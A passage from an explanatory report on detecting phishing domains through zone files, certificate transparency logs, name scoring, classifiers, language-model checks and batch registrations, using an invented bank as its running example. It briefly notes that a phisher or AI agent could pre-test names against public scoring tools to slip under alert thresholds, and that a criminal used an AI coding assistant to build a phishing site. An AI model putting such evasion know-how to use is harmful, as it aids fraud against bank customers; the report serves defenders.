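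The researchers propose limiting access to approved parties such as network operators, law enforcement and researchers. They point to ICANN's system for requesting non-public registration data as a model. Careful vetting would be important, since Verisign's licences evidently didn't prevent misuse. The potential gain is large, because a fast feed would show tarnwickbank-login.com within minutes, even if the phisher hadn't requested a certificate.

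The idea is still a proposal. In Prague, Sommese said that he and KC Claffy, a co-author of *DarkDNS*, were proposing that ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee study it. In a public comment to ICANN that October, Sommese (2025) argued that a measurable fraction of malicious domains escapes detection because outsiders lack timely data on zone changes.

### What the records leave out

Country endings are the largest gap in the zone files. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a study of websites' rules on AI training, used lists of domains under five European country endings. The Slovak registry publishes all 493,505 of its domains, but the German, Hungarian, Czech and Polish registries don't publish theirs, so for those the study relied on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl's list covered only 13% of the registered .de domains. The Polish list covered 31%,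 even after the researchers added older crawls and followed links. A phishing site a few hours old is even less likely to appear in such an archive.

A few other countries are more open. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of why attackers choose particular registrars, obtained the full zones for Sweden's .se, Switzerland's .ch and two smaller domain endings by zone transfer, in which a name server sends all its records on request.

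The CT logs partly fill the gap, since CAs log certificates for domains under any ending. Sommese and two other researchers had earlier used the logs to identify more than half of the domains under several country endings. If the phisher chose tarnwickbank-login.de instead of the .com name, Tarnwick Bank would have to rely on the logs or a passive DNS feed.

Even a perfect list of registrations would miss phishing sites that don't use a new domain. Passive DNS can pick up a hostname on a shared hosting platform even when a wildcard certificate keeps it out of the CT logs.

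Passive DNS doesn't help detect a phishing page on the bakery's hacked website, because victims look up the same hostname as the bakery's customers. The detection method in *MANTIS* also fails here, because it evaluates a domain partly by the domains that share its hosting, and the domains hosted alongside the bakery's are mostly legitimate. *MANTIS* suggests examining the page's content instead, which is possible only once the page is online.

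*DarkDNS* counted registered domains, so it can't show how much phishing falls into these gaps. That share could change if agents make it easier to open platform accounts, but no one has measured that yet.

### The certificate logs in 2026

The number of records in CT logs overstates the number of certificates, because the logs contain many records for the same certificate. *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), an article by the web data company TechnologyChecker.io, uses Cloudflare's figures to put the total at about 18 billion records from July to September 2026, or roughly 195 million a day. A CA logs the precertificate and often the final certificate as well, and sends entries to more than one log. DigiCert notes that Chrome's rules now require CAs to log both versions.

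Other figures suggest that CAs issue far fewer certificates, probably between 10 and 20 million a day. Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, accounted for about 100 million of those daily records but reported that it was frequently issuing ten million certificates a day (Let's Encrypt, 2025). CertObserver's *When are TLS certificates renewed, and how often after expiration?* counted individual certificates and found that 316.6 million expired in May 2026, about ten million a day. Let's Encrypt had issued just over half of them.

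Sudden jumps in the totals can also be mistaken for waves of new websites. Cloudflare's count rose by 55% between July and August 2026. *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* attributes the rise to Cloudflare collecting more of the existing entries, since records of precertificates more than doubled while records of final certificates rose by only 19%.

A newer type of certificate transparency log, the static log, lets monitors download entries as ordinary files that are easy to copy and cache, which makes the log much cheaper to run. Feisty Duck, which publishes a newsletter on encryption, put the cost of the first static log at about $10,000 a year. Chrome requires static logs to publish each entry within a minute rather than a day.

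Let's Encrypt (2025) announced that it would stop adding entries to its older logs on 30 November 2025 and shut them down three months later. On 27 March 2026 it began sending its certificates mainly to static logs, according to *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, a post on the forum where log operators and browser makers discuss policy. The other large certificate authorities still mostly used logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo.

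A monitor that can read only the older logs, and not the newer static ones, may miss many certificates from Let's Encrypt, the largest CA. Let's Encrypt is free and automated, which would suit a phisher or an AI agent. According to *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026*, static logs held 39% of all records that quarter, up from 24% a year earlier, though Cloudflare's wider collection probably explains part of the increase.

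Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. Since March 2026 a new certificate can last at most 200 days, and the limit falls to 100 days in 2027. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* (2026), the final limit will be 47 days from 15 March 2029. Let's Encrypt certificates still last 90 days by default, but the organization plans a maximum of 45 days by February 2028 and already offers six-day certificates.

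As well as shortening certificate lifetimes, Let's Encrypt will cut how long it can reuse a check of who controls a domain, from 30 days to seven hours by 2028. It should then rarely issue certificates for domains that no longer exist, an error that inflated the first count of transient domains in *DarkDNS*.

### Telling a first certificate from a renewal

Shorter certificate lifetimes make new sites harder to pick out, because websites must renew more often and a renewal looks almost the same in the log as a first certificate. CertObserver found that sites most often renew about a month before expiry. At that rate, a site with 90-day certificates would need about six a year. With 45-day certificates renewed two weeks early, it would need about twelve. The phisher's first certificate for tarnwickbank-login.com would still add only one entry, so the share of entries that come from new sites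 would fall by about half.

A log entry doesn't show whether a certificate is a renewal, so a monitor has to infer this from the names, most obviously by looking for an earlier certificate with exactly the same list. CertObserver did this for its 316.6 million certificates and found no matching renewal for 27.7% of them, or 87.6 million. Some of those sites had presumably closed, but many may have renewed with a changed list, as Tarnwick Bank would if it added a hostname for its new app. If half of the 87.6 million were renewed this way, a monitor that matched whole lists would count about 1.4 million renewals a day as new sites.

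It works better to split the list and check each registered domain separately. Suppose a monitor receives a certificate for tarnwickbank.com and app.tarnwickbank.com. It finds tarnwickbank.com in the latest zone file, or in its own store of names from earlier certificates, and treats the site as an existing one. It then receives a certificate for tarnwickbank-login.com, which is in neither place. The monitor looks up the creation date through RDAP, finds that the domain is an hour old, and flags it for closer review.

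Checking only certificates for newly registered domains excludes nearly all certificates. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026), a study of records that outlive the domains they refer to, used the *DarkDNS* group's public feed to collect certificates for 23.6 million newly registered domains between October 2025 and mid-April 2026. That is about 120,000 new domains a day, equal to around 1% of the number of certificates that certificate authorities issue daily. The study found 52.2 million certificates for those domains, an average of more than two each, so a monitor also needs to remember which new domains it has already reported.

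Checking only the registered domain misses new hostnames under old domains, such as tarnwickbank.bakery.example, which an intruder might create on a hacked site. A monitor can catch these by storing full hostnames, but then it has far more to examine. In Farsight's one-day count from 2015, new hostnames outnumbered new domains by more than 40 to one.

A monitor may also miss a new registration when a phisher buys a lapsed domain, because it may already have the name stored and treat the phisher's certificate as a renewal. The creation date would show that the registration is new, but a monitor can't look up the date of every domain it sees. Sommese and colleagues limited themselves to one RDAP query a second to avoid overloading the registries, which allows at most 86,400 queries a day. Tarnwick Bank could still look up the creation dates of the few names that resemble its own.

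## How well can software tell a lookalike domain from an innocent one?

Software is good at finding new domains whose names contain or resemble a company's name. It is much worse at picking out the ones phishers registered, because a name doesn't show who owns the domain or what the owner wants it for. Innocent domains also outnumber phishing domains so heavily in the public records that most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its error rate is low.

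### Scoring a name

Suppose Tarnwick Bank runs a monitor that gives each new domain name points for traits common in lookalikes, and alerts a member of staff at 80 points. The points here are invented, but Phishing Catcher, the open-source tool mentioned earlier, also adds up a score from simple rules. The monitor takes four steps:

1. Undo disguises. The monitor changes 0 to o, a Cyrillic а to a Latin a, and so on. The list has to be long: Fasllija, Enişer and Prünster, in *Phish-Hook*, found up to 41 characters that could pass for the letter i. Pairs of letters matter too. On a screen rn looks like m, so the monitor changes rn to m both in the new name and in the bank's. After that, tamwickbank.com matches tarnwickbank.com exactly.
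2. Measure the edit distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into another. The misspelling tarnwikbank.com is one deletion away from the real name. A limit of one or two works for a name of twelve letters, but it would catch too many ordinary words if the brand were as short as "live".
3. Find the brand inside longer names. The name tarnwickbank-login.com is six insertions away from the real one, so edit distance alone would miss it. The monitor therefore splits names at dots and hyphens, compares each piece with the brand, and searches the whole name for "tarnwick".
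4. Look for words that phishers use to get people to log in, such as "login", "secure", "verify" and "account".

A name that contains the brand gets 60 points, plus 20 for a disguised or misspelt brand and 25 for any of the words in the last step. Four invented purchases show how this works out:

| Domain | Points | Alert | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| tarnwickbank-login.com | 60 + 25 = 85 | Yes | A phisher |
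| tamwickbank.com | 60 + 20 = 80 | Yes | A phisher |
| payee-verify-centre.com | 25 | No | A phisher |
| tarnwickaccounts.com | 60 + 25 = 85 | Yes | A bookkeeper in the town of Tarnwick |

The bookkeeper's domain gets exactly the same score as tarnwickbank-login.com, so no threshold can separate them. The bank could search for "tarnwickbank" instead of "tarnwick" to avoid flagging the bookkeeper, but then the monitor would miss tarnwick-login.com. Either search would miss payee-verify-centre.com because it doesn't contain any bank's name, which the phisher can put in the email and on the page instead.

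Misses like this are common. *Content-Agnostic Detection of Phishing Domains using Certificate Transparency and Passive DNS* (AlSabah, Nabeel and colleagues, 2022) tested an existing lookalike checker that compares names with hundreds of popular brands. The checker flagged only 17.7% of the paper's phishing domains, along with 8% of its innocent ones. One of the innocent names was premiersurgoogle.ca, which is French for "first on Google" and belonged to a search marketing business.

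A phisher can also run a public scoring tool on a list of candidate names before buying one. An agent could do this in seconds and pick the most convincing name that scores below the tool's threshold for flagging a domain. This is an inference from how the tools work, and researchers have not observed agents doing it.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's usefulness depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the names it examines that really are phishing. Assume that a detector reads 1,000,000 names, 1,000 of them phishing, and that it catches 90% of the phishing names and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

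- True alarms: 90% of 1,000 = 900
- False alarms: 1% of 999,000 = 9,990
- Share of alarms that are right: 900 / 10,890 = about 8%

The detector makes a mistake on only one honest name in a hundred, but there are 999 honest names for every phishing one. If the base rate rises and the detector stays the same, the result changes completely:

| Phishing names per million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
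|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

To reach 91% at the lowest of these base rates, the detector's false-positive rate, the share of innocent names it flags, would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. It may be much easier to scan a set of names in which lookalikes are more common.

Newly registered domains are an obvious place to look for phishing. Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*, note that earlier studies consistently rate a domain's age among the strongest predictors of phishing. Some registrars and domain endings also have a higher share of new domains bought for abuse, so a security company could concentrate on those. Tarnwick Bank can narrow the search further, to new names that resemble its own.

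Narrowing the search misses any phishing outside the chosen set, including pages on hacked websites and on domains that the phisher bought long before. AlSabah and colleagues traced phishing domains that first appeared in the CT logs in 2020 and found that half were already between 1 and 300 days old, so a 30-day age limit would exclude some of them.

Filtering may also make the detector less accurate on the names that remain. The table uses the same error rates before and after filtering, but the innocent names that pass a good filter are the ones that look most like phishing. If Tarnwick Bank keeps only names containing "tarnwick", scoring them again for "tarnwick" adds no information. The bank needs different evidence, such as who registered the domain or which other domains are linked to it.

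Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. An analyst who spends ten seconds on a screenshot of each site could check all 10,890 alarms in about 30 hours and find the 900 phishing domains among them. A registrar that automatically suspended every flagged domain would suspend 9,990 innocent ones.

### Judging a domain before its page exists

Researchers have tried to improve on name scoring with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. A classifier uses features, measurable properties such as the number of hyphens in a name. The best-known attempts to catch phishing by applying classifiers to CT logs date from 2019 to 2022.

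Fasllija and colleagues presented Phish-Hook in 2019. It reads only the names in a log entry and the CA that issued the certificate, from which it computes eight features:

- near matches to words on a list of brands and login terms
- exact matches to those words
- many nested subdomains
- many hyphens
- a familiar ending such as "com" in the middle of the name
- a top-level domain popular with abusers, such as .top
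- a random-looking string of characters
- a certificate from a free CA

The researchers had no verified labels for the logs, so they used their own scoring rules to sort about 600,000 entries into five levels of suspicion. The rules put 223 entries in the highest level and 602,676 in the lowest. The researchers then trained the classifiers on those labels, which teaches a classifier to copy the rules, including their mistakes.

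Fasllija and colleagues measured Phish-Hook's best published accuracy, 91.6%, on a public collection of 11,055 websites that didn't come from CT logs and had a far larger share of phishing than those logs do. The result therefore doesn't establish how well Phish-Hook would do on a live stream of certificates. An error rate of about 8% on ten million certificates a day would mean about 800,000 mistakes daily.

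In a 2021 study, Drichel and colleagues trained their own classifiers on 56,479 phishing certificates and the same number of ordinary ones. The classifiers used up to 126 features, of which 55 described the domain names, 49 recorded particular keywords, and 22 came from other parts of the certificate. The team then applied the classifiers to all 22.5 million certificates added to a group of Google's logs in the first week of May 2020. They waited until December to check the results, so that blocklists had time to add the phishing sites.

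They also tested Phishing Catcher and a program by Sakurai and colleagues that derives name patterns from known phishing sites. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted every program to produce the same number of false alarms:

| Program | True alarms alongside 2,251 false ones | True alarms alongside 22,510 false ones |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing Catcher (hand-written rules) | 110 | 1,102 |
| Sakurai and colleagues (name patterns) | 117 | 242 |
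| Best random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 55 | 272 |
| Best neural network | 36 | 366 |

Even with the best result in each column, only about 5% of alarms were right. Phishing Catcher's 1,102 true alarms were 1.7% of the phishing certificates in the test, which implies about 65,000 phishing certificates, or three in every thousand certificates. That base rate is three times the one in the first calculation above, yet fewer than 8% of alarms were right.

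The trained classifiers probably did worse than hand-written rules because of their training data. Drichel and colleagues collected phishing certificates from reported phishing sites, and they cite estimates that 62–73% of such sites run on hacked servers. A hacked business's certificate looks like any other business's, so labelling many of these certificates as phishing trains a classifier to find differences that don't exist.

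Hacked sites also make a test on real logs harder than one on a balanced set. They count among the 65,000 phishing certificates, but nothing in their certificates could reveal them, so the detection rates look very low. Wildcard certificates hide the subdomains that would reveal some other phishing sites. The test is also harder because phishing certificates made up half of the training set but only about one in 350 certificates in the logs.

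Nobody knows for every certificate in a real log whether it belongs to a phishing site. Drichel and colleagues had to count a correct alarm as false if the phishing site never reached a blocklist, so the true share of correct alarms was probably above 5%. Checking by hand doesn't fully solve this. In early trials, they found several phishing sites that no blocklist had recorded, but far more empty or placeholder pages, any of which might have become a phishing site later.

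### Adding a domain's history

AlSabah and colleagues got much better results by giving the classifier more information, over 80 features in all, drawn from names, a domain's whole certificate history, and passive DNS. They also took their innocent examples from the logs, whereas most earlier researchers had used lists of popular websites. Popular sites are old and well run, which makes them unrealistically easy to tell from phishing sites.

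Certificate history helped distinguish phishing domains from innocent ones. About 30% of the phishing domains with several certificates obtained them in quick succession, compared with 0.3% of the innocent ones. One phishing domain, fakeid.top, obtained 225 certificates in about 18 months, many of them on consecutive days. The researchers suspect that badly configured renewal software explains some of this.

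On a set of 12,000 phishing and 12,000 innocent domains, the classifier caught 90% of the phishing domains, and 98% of its alarms were right. The false-positive rate depended heavily on which features it used:

| Features | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Names only | 24% |
| CT logs only | 9.8% |
| Passive DNS only | 5.9% |
| All together | 0.3% |

Domain names were by far the weakest evidence. If 1,000 out of a million names were phishing names, a false-positive rate of 24% would produce about 240,000 false alarms.

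The published figures for the full classifier are not quite consistent. If it caught 90% of 12,000 phishing domains and 98% of its alarms were right, it must have flagged about 220 innocent domains. That is a false-positive rate of 1.8%, but the published rate is 0.3%. In the assumed million, about 23% of alarms would be right at the published rate, but only 5% at 1.8%.

In a live trial on 28 January 2021, AlSabah and colleagues ran the classifier on one batch of about 25,000 domains from the CT logs. It flagged 492, and a manual check found that only 21 of those were false alarms, so about 96% of the flags were correct.

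That check was lenient, however, because the researchers accepted some domains that had no phishing page yet, including supportt-paypal.com, which was up for sale. After a week, they had confirmed 320 of the 492 (65%) using blocklists. The trial covered only ten minutes' worth of certificates and produced 21 false alarms, a rate of about 3,000 a day.

Early warning is harder because a new domain has little history to examine. An hour after registration, tarnwickbank-login.com has one certificate and a handful of DNS lookups, and so does the piano teacher's new booking site. The innocent domains in the study typically had about two years of certificates and the phishing domains one year, so some of the classifier's success may come from telling newer domains from older ones. If so, its advantage would shrink if it were used only on newly registered domains. An agent that buys a domain and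 sets up the site in a single run would leave the least history. The points about domain age and agents are inferences, since the study didn't report results for new domains separately.

More recent work from Denmark supports the choice of realistic innocent examples. Pelekoudas and colleagues worked with the Danish registry to compare 762 reported phishing domains under .dk with 1,260 popular domains and 2,000 little-visited ones. The phishing domains differed from the popular ones in several ways but closely resembled the little-visited ones. The search service they used had certificates for 88% of the popular domains, but for only 43% of the little-visited domains and 35% of the phishing ones. They concluded that no single feature identifies phishing reliably and that several might help in combination, though they didn't build a detector to test whether a combination would work.

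### What language models add

Checking domains against a list of famous brands won't protect Tarnwick Bank if the bank isn't on the list. *DomainLynx* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2024) describes a system that pairs each domain with one it might imitate and has a language model assess the threat. The system is meant to catch imitations of less prominent brands and tricks that fixed rules don't cover.

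In *Training Large Language Models for Advanced Typosquatting Detection*, Welch (2025) trained a small language model, Phi-4, on about 2,300 examples of misspelt and otherwise deceptive names. The trained model classified 98% of a test set correctly, up from 91% without the training. The test set had just over 400 names, so the model made about eight mistakes. More than half the names were lookalikes, and another language model generated some of them. Real phishers' names may be harder to classify, and they would be far rarer in a real stream of new domains.

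One of the model's mistakes was to flag duke-energy.com, the real address of the American power company Duke Energy. Lookalike domains often combine a brand, a hyphen and an ordinary word, but companies also use this pattern for their own sites.

A domain that looks like an imitation of a brand's may belong to the brand itself. Google owns google2.com and google-web.com, probably to keep them away from phishers. In *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) asked four models from Google and Anthropic whether a brand owned a given domain. They tested 36 brands that phishers often imitate, using up to 50 domains that each brand owned and 50 that it didn't.

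The models nearly always answered no when given only the domain name. They failed to recognise 74–92% of the brands' own domains, which a detector might then have reported as phishing. The failure rate dropped to 20–33% when the models could look up who had registered the domain. Web search alone helped little and sometimes made the answers worse, partly because many searches failed.

The most accurate combination was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with both search and registration lookups. It wrongly cleared one of the 1,795 domains that the brands didn't own, but it also rejected 295 of the 1,498 domains that they owned.

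Those results may overstate how much the lookups help. Mashood and Nabeel used registration records to decide which domains the brands owned, so the lookups gave the models much of the same evidence that had determined the correct answers. A lookup would help less with a domain whose owner used a privacy service.

The models were far better at naming the brand a domain referred to, and two of the four got it right about 89% of the time from the name alone. So a language model can often tell that tarnwickbank-login.com refers to Tarnwick Bank, but it needs registration data to judge whether the bank owns it. Newer models may have learned more of a company's domains in training, but that training can't cover a domain registered this morning.

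Tarnwick Bank can easily solve this problem by keeping a list of its own domains and making its marketing department add new ones before launch. The problem is harder for registrars and security companies that watch for thousands of brands, because they don't have such lists.

### Listing likely lookalikes in advance

All of these methods work only after someone has registered a domain. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried to predict the names beforehand. Language models sometimes invent plausible web addresses that don't exist, and a criminal who registers such a domain could receive visitors from an AI system that sends them there. Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting* (2026) describes a way to collect these invented domains and watch for their registration.

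The researchers wrote 685,339 prompts about 913 brands, asking for things like the billing portal of a postal service's online marketplace. They ran the prompts on two small models from 2025 at three levels of randomness. The models produced 2.1 million different web addresses, and the researchers looked up each one. Threat databases already listed 13,229 (0.6%) as malicious, and another 809,455 (37%) didn't work.

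Unit 42 extracted about 250,000 unregistered domains from the addresses that didn't work and put them on a watchlist. It gave priority to domains that both models invented or that came up even at the lowest randomness setting. When someone registered a domain on the list, the system checked the owner and the page, and dropped the domain if it belonged to the brand or was otherwise harmless.

The figure of 250,000 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. By Unit 42's breakdown, only about 87,630 of the failed addresses used an unregistered domain. The others added an invented page or subdomain to an existing domain. Even if all 87,630 had used different domains, the list would be about a third as long as claimed.

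The method produced some hits. On 8 March 2026 the models generated a domain resembling that of a postal service's marketplace, and on 31 March a criminal registered it and put up a phishing site. Another generated domain imitated a national postal service's app, and someone registered it 51 days after the prediction and used it to spread a malicious Android app. Unit 42 lists three more cases with gaps of 35 to 45 days, including a bank lookalike that had a previous owner. In a sixth case, the prediction came 11 months after a phisher had bought the domain.

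Five successful predictions are very few for a watchlist of that size. Unit 42 doesn't report how many of the listed domains people later registered, or how many of those were harmless, so nobody can calculate how often an alert would be right. It also didn't compare the list with a simpler one that adds common words to each brand. One of the hits was a betting company's name followed by "-login", which any such list would include. The name-scoring monitor described above would have flagged that domain the day it was registered.

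A watchlist could still be useful to a brand owner. Tarnwick Bank could generate its own list for very little money and buy the most likely names itself. It couldn't do this with a detector that only flags domains after they are registered. It could also use the list to rank alerts. Mashood and Nabeel found that newer models still invent domains, particularly for brands with few real ones, so this source of names is unlikely to disappear soon.

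The study is much weaker evidence about the names that AI agents would choose to register, because its prompts asked for addresses that supposedly existed already. An agent setting up a site has to find a name that is available, affordable and suited to its operator's instructions, though a criminal operator may dictate the name. The two models were also small and cheap, and most agents that buy domains probably run on more capable ones.

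The postal marketplace case comes closest to a link. The criminal built the phishing site with an AI coding assistant, and Unit 42 concludes that the criminal and Unit 42's own system arrived at the domain through the same tendencies of language models. The evidence it describes shows that the assistant copied the shop and wrote the site's code, but not that it chose the domain.

Agents might favour the same names that language models invent when asked for a link, but that's a guess until someone tests it. Researchers could do so fairly cheaply by giving agents ordinary website projects, recording the names each agent tries to buy without completing the orders, and comparing those names with a watchlist made in advance.

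## What do batches and shared infrastructure show that a single name does not?

People who buy domains for abuse often buy several, so a name that looks harmless by itself can look suspicious alongside the others. For example, Tarnwick Bank's name monitor raised no alert for payee-verify-centre.com. The bank would look again if it learned that someone had bought the domain three seconds after tarnwickbank-login.com, through the same registrar and with the same name servers.

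Most malicious domains probably don't contain a well-known brand. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, searched 1.36 million domains that attackers seemed to have registered for brands from the 10,000 most popular websites. Only 8.4% contained one, and even that may be too high. Help Net Security's *The assembly line behind 1.5 million malicious domains* points out that this kind of matching picks up common letter sequences as well as deliberate imitations. The second most common brand was Logitech, with 5,900 domains containing "logi", the first four letters of "login". But the search would miss imitations of a bank as small as Tarnwick.

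### Finding a batch without the buyer's name

Outsiders can seldom see a buyer's details any more, so Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues, in *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches*, used only technical records to look for batch registrations, meaning many domains registered close together in time by what appears to be one customer. They work for ICANN, which gets registration data directly from the registries of generic endings. They took 16.6 million domains registered between January and March 2025 and went through four steps:

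1. Put domains in the same group if they have the same registrar and the same name servers.
2. Within each group, link domains registered no more than five seconds apart. Each run of linked domains is a batch, which can last for minutes if no gap exceeds five seconds.
3. Discard batches with fewer than 10 domains or more than 1,000.
4. Keep the remaining batches only if their names have something in common.

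The last step splits each name into overlapping three-character pieces. The score for two names is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of different pieces in the two names together. For example, login123 and 456login have six pieces each and share three (log, ogi and gin), which leaves nine different pieces and a score of 3/9, or 0.33. A batch passes if its first name scores at least 0.3 on average against the others.

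A batch can also pass if its names differ statistically from those of 500 popular domains on at least two of five measures, such as length and the share of digits. This second test catches random-looking, program-generated names.

Ten invented registrations show how the first three steps work. A and B are registrars, and X and Y are sets of name servers.

| Time | Domain | Registrar | Name servers |
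|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | tarnwickbank-login.com | A | X |
| 10:00:03 | payee-verify-centre.com | A | X |
| 10:00:05 | pellworth-plumbing.com | B | X |
| 10:00:07 | account-notice-desk.com | A | X |
| 10:00:08 | dunmarrow-cycling.com | A | Y |
| 10:00:11 | card-review-team.com | A | X |
| 10:00:15 | refund-status-hub.com | A | X |
| 10:00:19 | brambleford-cafe.com | A | X |
| 10:00:31 | ostlewick-weddings.com | A | X |
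| 10:02:40 | marrowby-dental.com | A | X |

The first step removes the plumber and the cycling club, because one used another registrar and the other had different name servers. The second removes the wedding planner and the dentist, because they bought their domains too late. The remaining batch of six contains the phisher's five domains and one that a café owner happened to buy four seconds after the phisher's last. The third step then discards the whole batch because it is too small.

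The café shows why the researchers ignore small batches. Suppose that strangers buy domains at random through one registrar with the same name servers, at an average of one a minute. The share of them with another purchase within five seconds, before or after, is:

1 − e^(−10/60) = about 15%

Almost none of these unrelated buyers would land in a chain of ten registrations. But if together they bought a domain every five seconds on average, about 7% of them would be in a chain of ten or more by chance, and only comparing the names could rule them out. Probably only the largest registrars sell domains that quickly.

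Cheadle and colleagues checked a sample of batches against the account records of one medium-sized registrar and found no false batches of ten or more domains. They might have found some at a much busier registrar. An earlier system, PREDATOR, looked for bursts of registrations at each registrar in five-minute windows, which would group together many more unrelated registrants.

### How suspicious is a batch?

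The first two steps put 42% of all new domains in batches. After the filters, 16% remained, or about 2.7 million domains. The researchers compared these with blocklists for spam, phishing, malware and the servers that criminals use to control infected computers. They waited at least 60 days after each registration to allow time for malicious domains to be listed.

| Blocklisted for | Share found in filtered batches | Likelihood of listing, compared with domains outside these batches |
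|---|---|---|
| Spam | 45.7% | 4.4 times |
| Phishing | 24.2% | 1.7 times |
| Malware | 22.2% | 1.5 times |
| Control servers | 14.3% | 0.9 times |

The last column is calculated from percentages published by Cheadle and colleagues, who don't report it themselves. The figures for malware and control servers are based on only a few thousand domains.

Batch registration is a strong sign of spam but a much weaker sign of phishing. Just over 2% of domains in batches were blocklisted for phishing, compared with about 1.3% of other new domains. If Tarnwick Bank blocked every batch, about 98 of every 100 domains it blocked would have no phishing report against them.

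People buy domains in bulk for many honest reasons. Deacon's *Bulk Registrations Uncovered* lists brand protection, marketing campaigns and speculation by domain investors. A franchise might buy one name for each town where it has a shop. Tarnwick Bank might buy 40 lookalikes of its own name in one afternoon to keep them away from phishers. That batch would pass every filter, and its names would look more like phishing than those in most phishers' batches.

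Some batches with few blocklisted domains may still be malicious. At a few registrars, more than half of new domains came in batches, but fewer than 1% were on blocklists. The researchers looked at some of the domains from one of these registrars and found many Chinese-language shops that stayed online only briefly. They suspect some were fake shops, which their blocklists don't cover.

A batch of registrations is a more useful signal when combined with other evidence. Unit 42 built a detector that looks for bulk registration and for registrars and name servers with a history of abuse. Unit 42 reports that the detector finds malicious domains 9.25 days earlier on average than a public scanning service does.

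### Bulk buying in 2026

Mashood and Nabeel collected 1.52 million malicious domains from VirusTotal, a service that checks web addresses with dozens of security scanners. VirusTotal had first seen each domain between January and May 2026, and at least five scanners had flagged it. The researchers concluded that attackers had created 89.3% of the domains and broken into the rest.

That split depends on a crude rule. The researchers counted a domain as hacked if it was among the 500,000 most popular sites or had been registered for at least three years, and counted the rest as created by attackers. A bakery's hacked two-year-old website would fall into the second group. The much higher estimate of hacked sites cited earlier is for phishing alone, while this study covers every kind of malicious domain.

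In this study, 77.9% of the attacker-created domains belonged to a batch, defined as at least five malicious domains with the same registrar and registration date. GNAME, the registrar attackers used most, sold 147,425 of the domains. That is about 135 a day if they were spread evenly over three years, the maximum age the rule allows. Nearly all of them would therefore count as batched even if each had a different buyer.

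Some of the bulk buying is surely real. On 6 February 2026, the registrar Namesilo sold 2,168 of these domains, the largest batch in the study. Many batches contain near-identical names, such as 10jfr.top and 10jgr.top, which look program-generated. But the true share of malicious domains bought in bulk could be well below 77.9%. The study has no harmless domains for comparison, so it can't show how often honest buyers would meet the same definition.

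### From one bad domain to its neighbours

A batch of domains becomes much more suspicious once one of them turns out to be malicious. If a customer reports tarnwickbank-login.com, the bank has good reason to investigate payee-verify-centre.com, which is in the same batch, before anyone receives a link to it.

This idea goes back to Felegyhazi, Kreibich and Paxson, in *On the Potential of Proactive Domain Blacklisting*, published in 2010. They started with 3,653 .com domains that an anti-spam blacklist had added that January, which they called seeds. They first tried treating every domain on the same name servers as related, but some of those servers belonged to large hosting companies with many honest customers. So they looked for two rarer events:

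- A seed moved to a name server whose own domain was less than a year old. Other domains that moved to the same server at the same time were suspects.
- A seed began to act as its own name server. Other domains that did this at the same time were suspects.

Keeping only the suspects with the same registrar and registration date as a seed left 12,799 domains, or 3.5 for every seed. About 73% of them later appeared on a blacklist or got the worst rating from a reputation service, and another 20% or so looked suspicious based on other sources. The method identified domains a median of about two days before an ordinary blacklist did.

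Those percentages exclude one group of 1,746 domains, part of a set of more than 80,000 registered under a single name in Albania. The researchers thought the group was malicious but couldn't confirm it. Including it lowers the confirmed share to 64% and raises the share that may have been benign from about 7% to 19%.

Cheadle and colleagues applied the same reasoning, treating a whole batch as malicious if one domain in it was on a blocklist. In one batch, all registered on 2 January 2025, 26-gg123.sbs was on a blocklist that day. Blocklists added seven similar names from the batch, such as 7-gg123.sbs and 28-gg123.sbs, over the next six days. Someone who blocked the whole batch on the first day would have blocked all seven before the lists did.

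Across the whole dataset, the researchers used 79,000 blocklisted domains to flag another 289,000. Only 23,000 of these (8%) appeared on a blocklist during the study. The others may include malicious domains that the blocklists missed or that nobody had used yet, and a manual check of a sample found no mistakes. But one bad domain can get a batch of up to 1,000 flagged, and in the example that would have included the café owner's domain. The researchers suggest acting only when a minimum share of a batch, such as 10%, is on a blocklist.

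### Following shared addresses

Phishers can buy domains months apart and still put them on the same machines. The system in *MANTIS* looks for this. It works in four steps:

1. Each day, collect about 3,000 newly flagged domains that attackers seem to have registered.
2. Use passive DNS to find the addresses of those domains, then the 200 domains that most recently appeared at each address, and then the addresses of those domains in turn.
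3. Draw a network that connects the domains to their addresses and the addresses to the larger networks they belong to.
4. Train a graph neural network, a model that judges each domain partly by its neighbours, on a week of this data, and use it to classify the unknown domains.

The approach works because attackers reuse machines. More than 80% of the addresses that hosted malicious domains on a given day had also hosted them in the previous week. Domains near those addresses were malicious 6.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% for domains in general.

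At its strictest published setting, the system catches 86.9% of malicious domains and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. The gain from looking in the right place is easy to calculate if those rates hold everywhere:

| Where the system looks | Malicious domains per million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 2,000 | 1,738 | 998 | 64% |
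| Near known bad domains | 63,000 | 54,747 | 937 | 98% |

Sharing infrastructure with malicious domains doesn't prove that a domain is malicious, since nearly 94% of the domains that did so were not known to be malicious. Models that used only the connections between domains and addresses flagged 12.8–21.1% of benign domains as malicious. The low error rate depends on adding facts about each domain and address, such as how often people look the domain up and how many other domains share its address.

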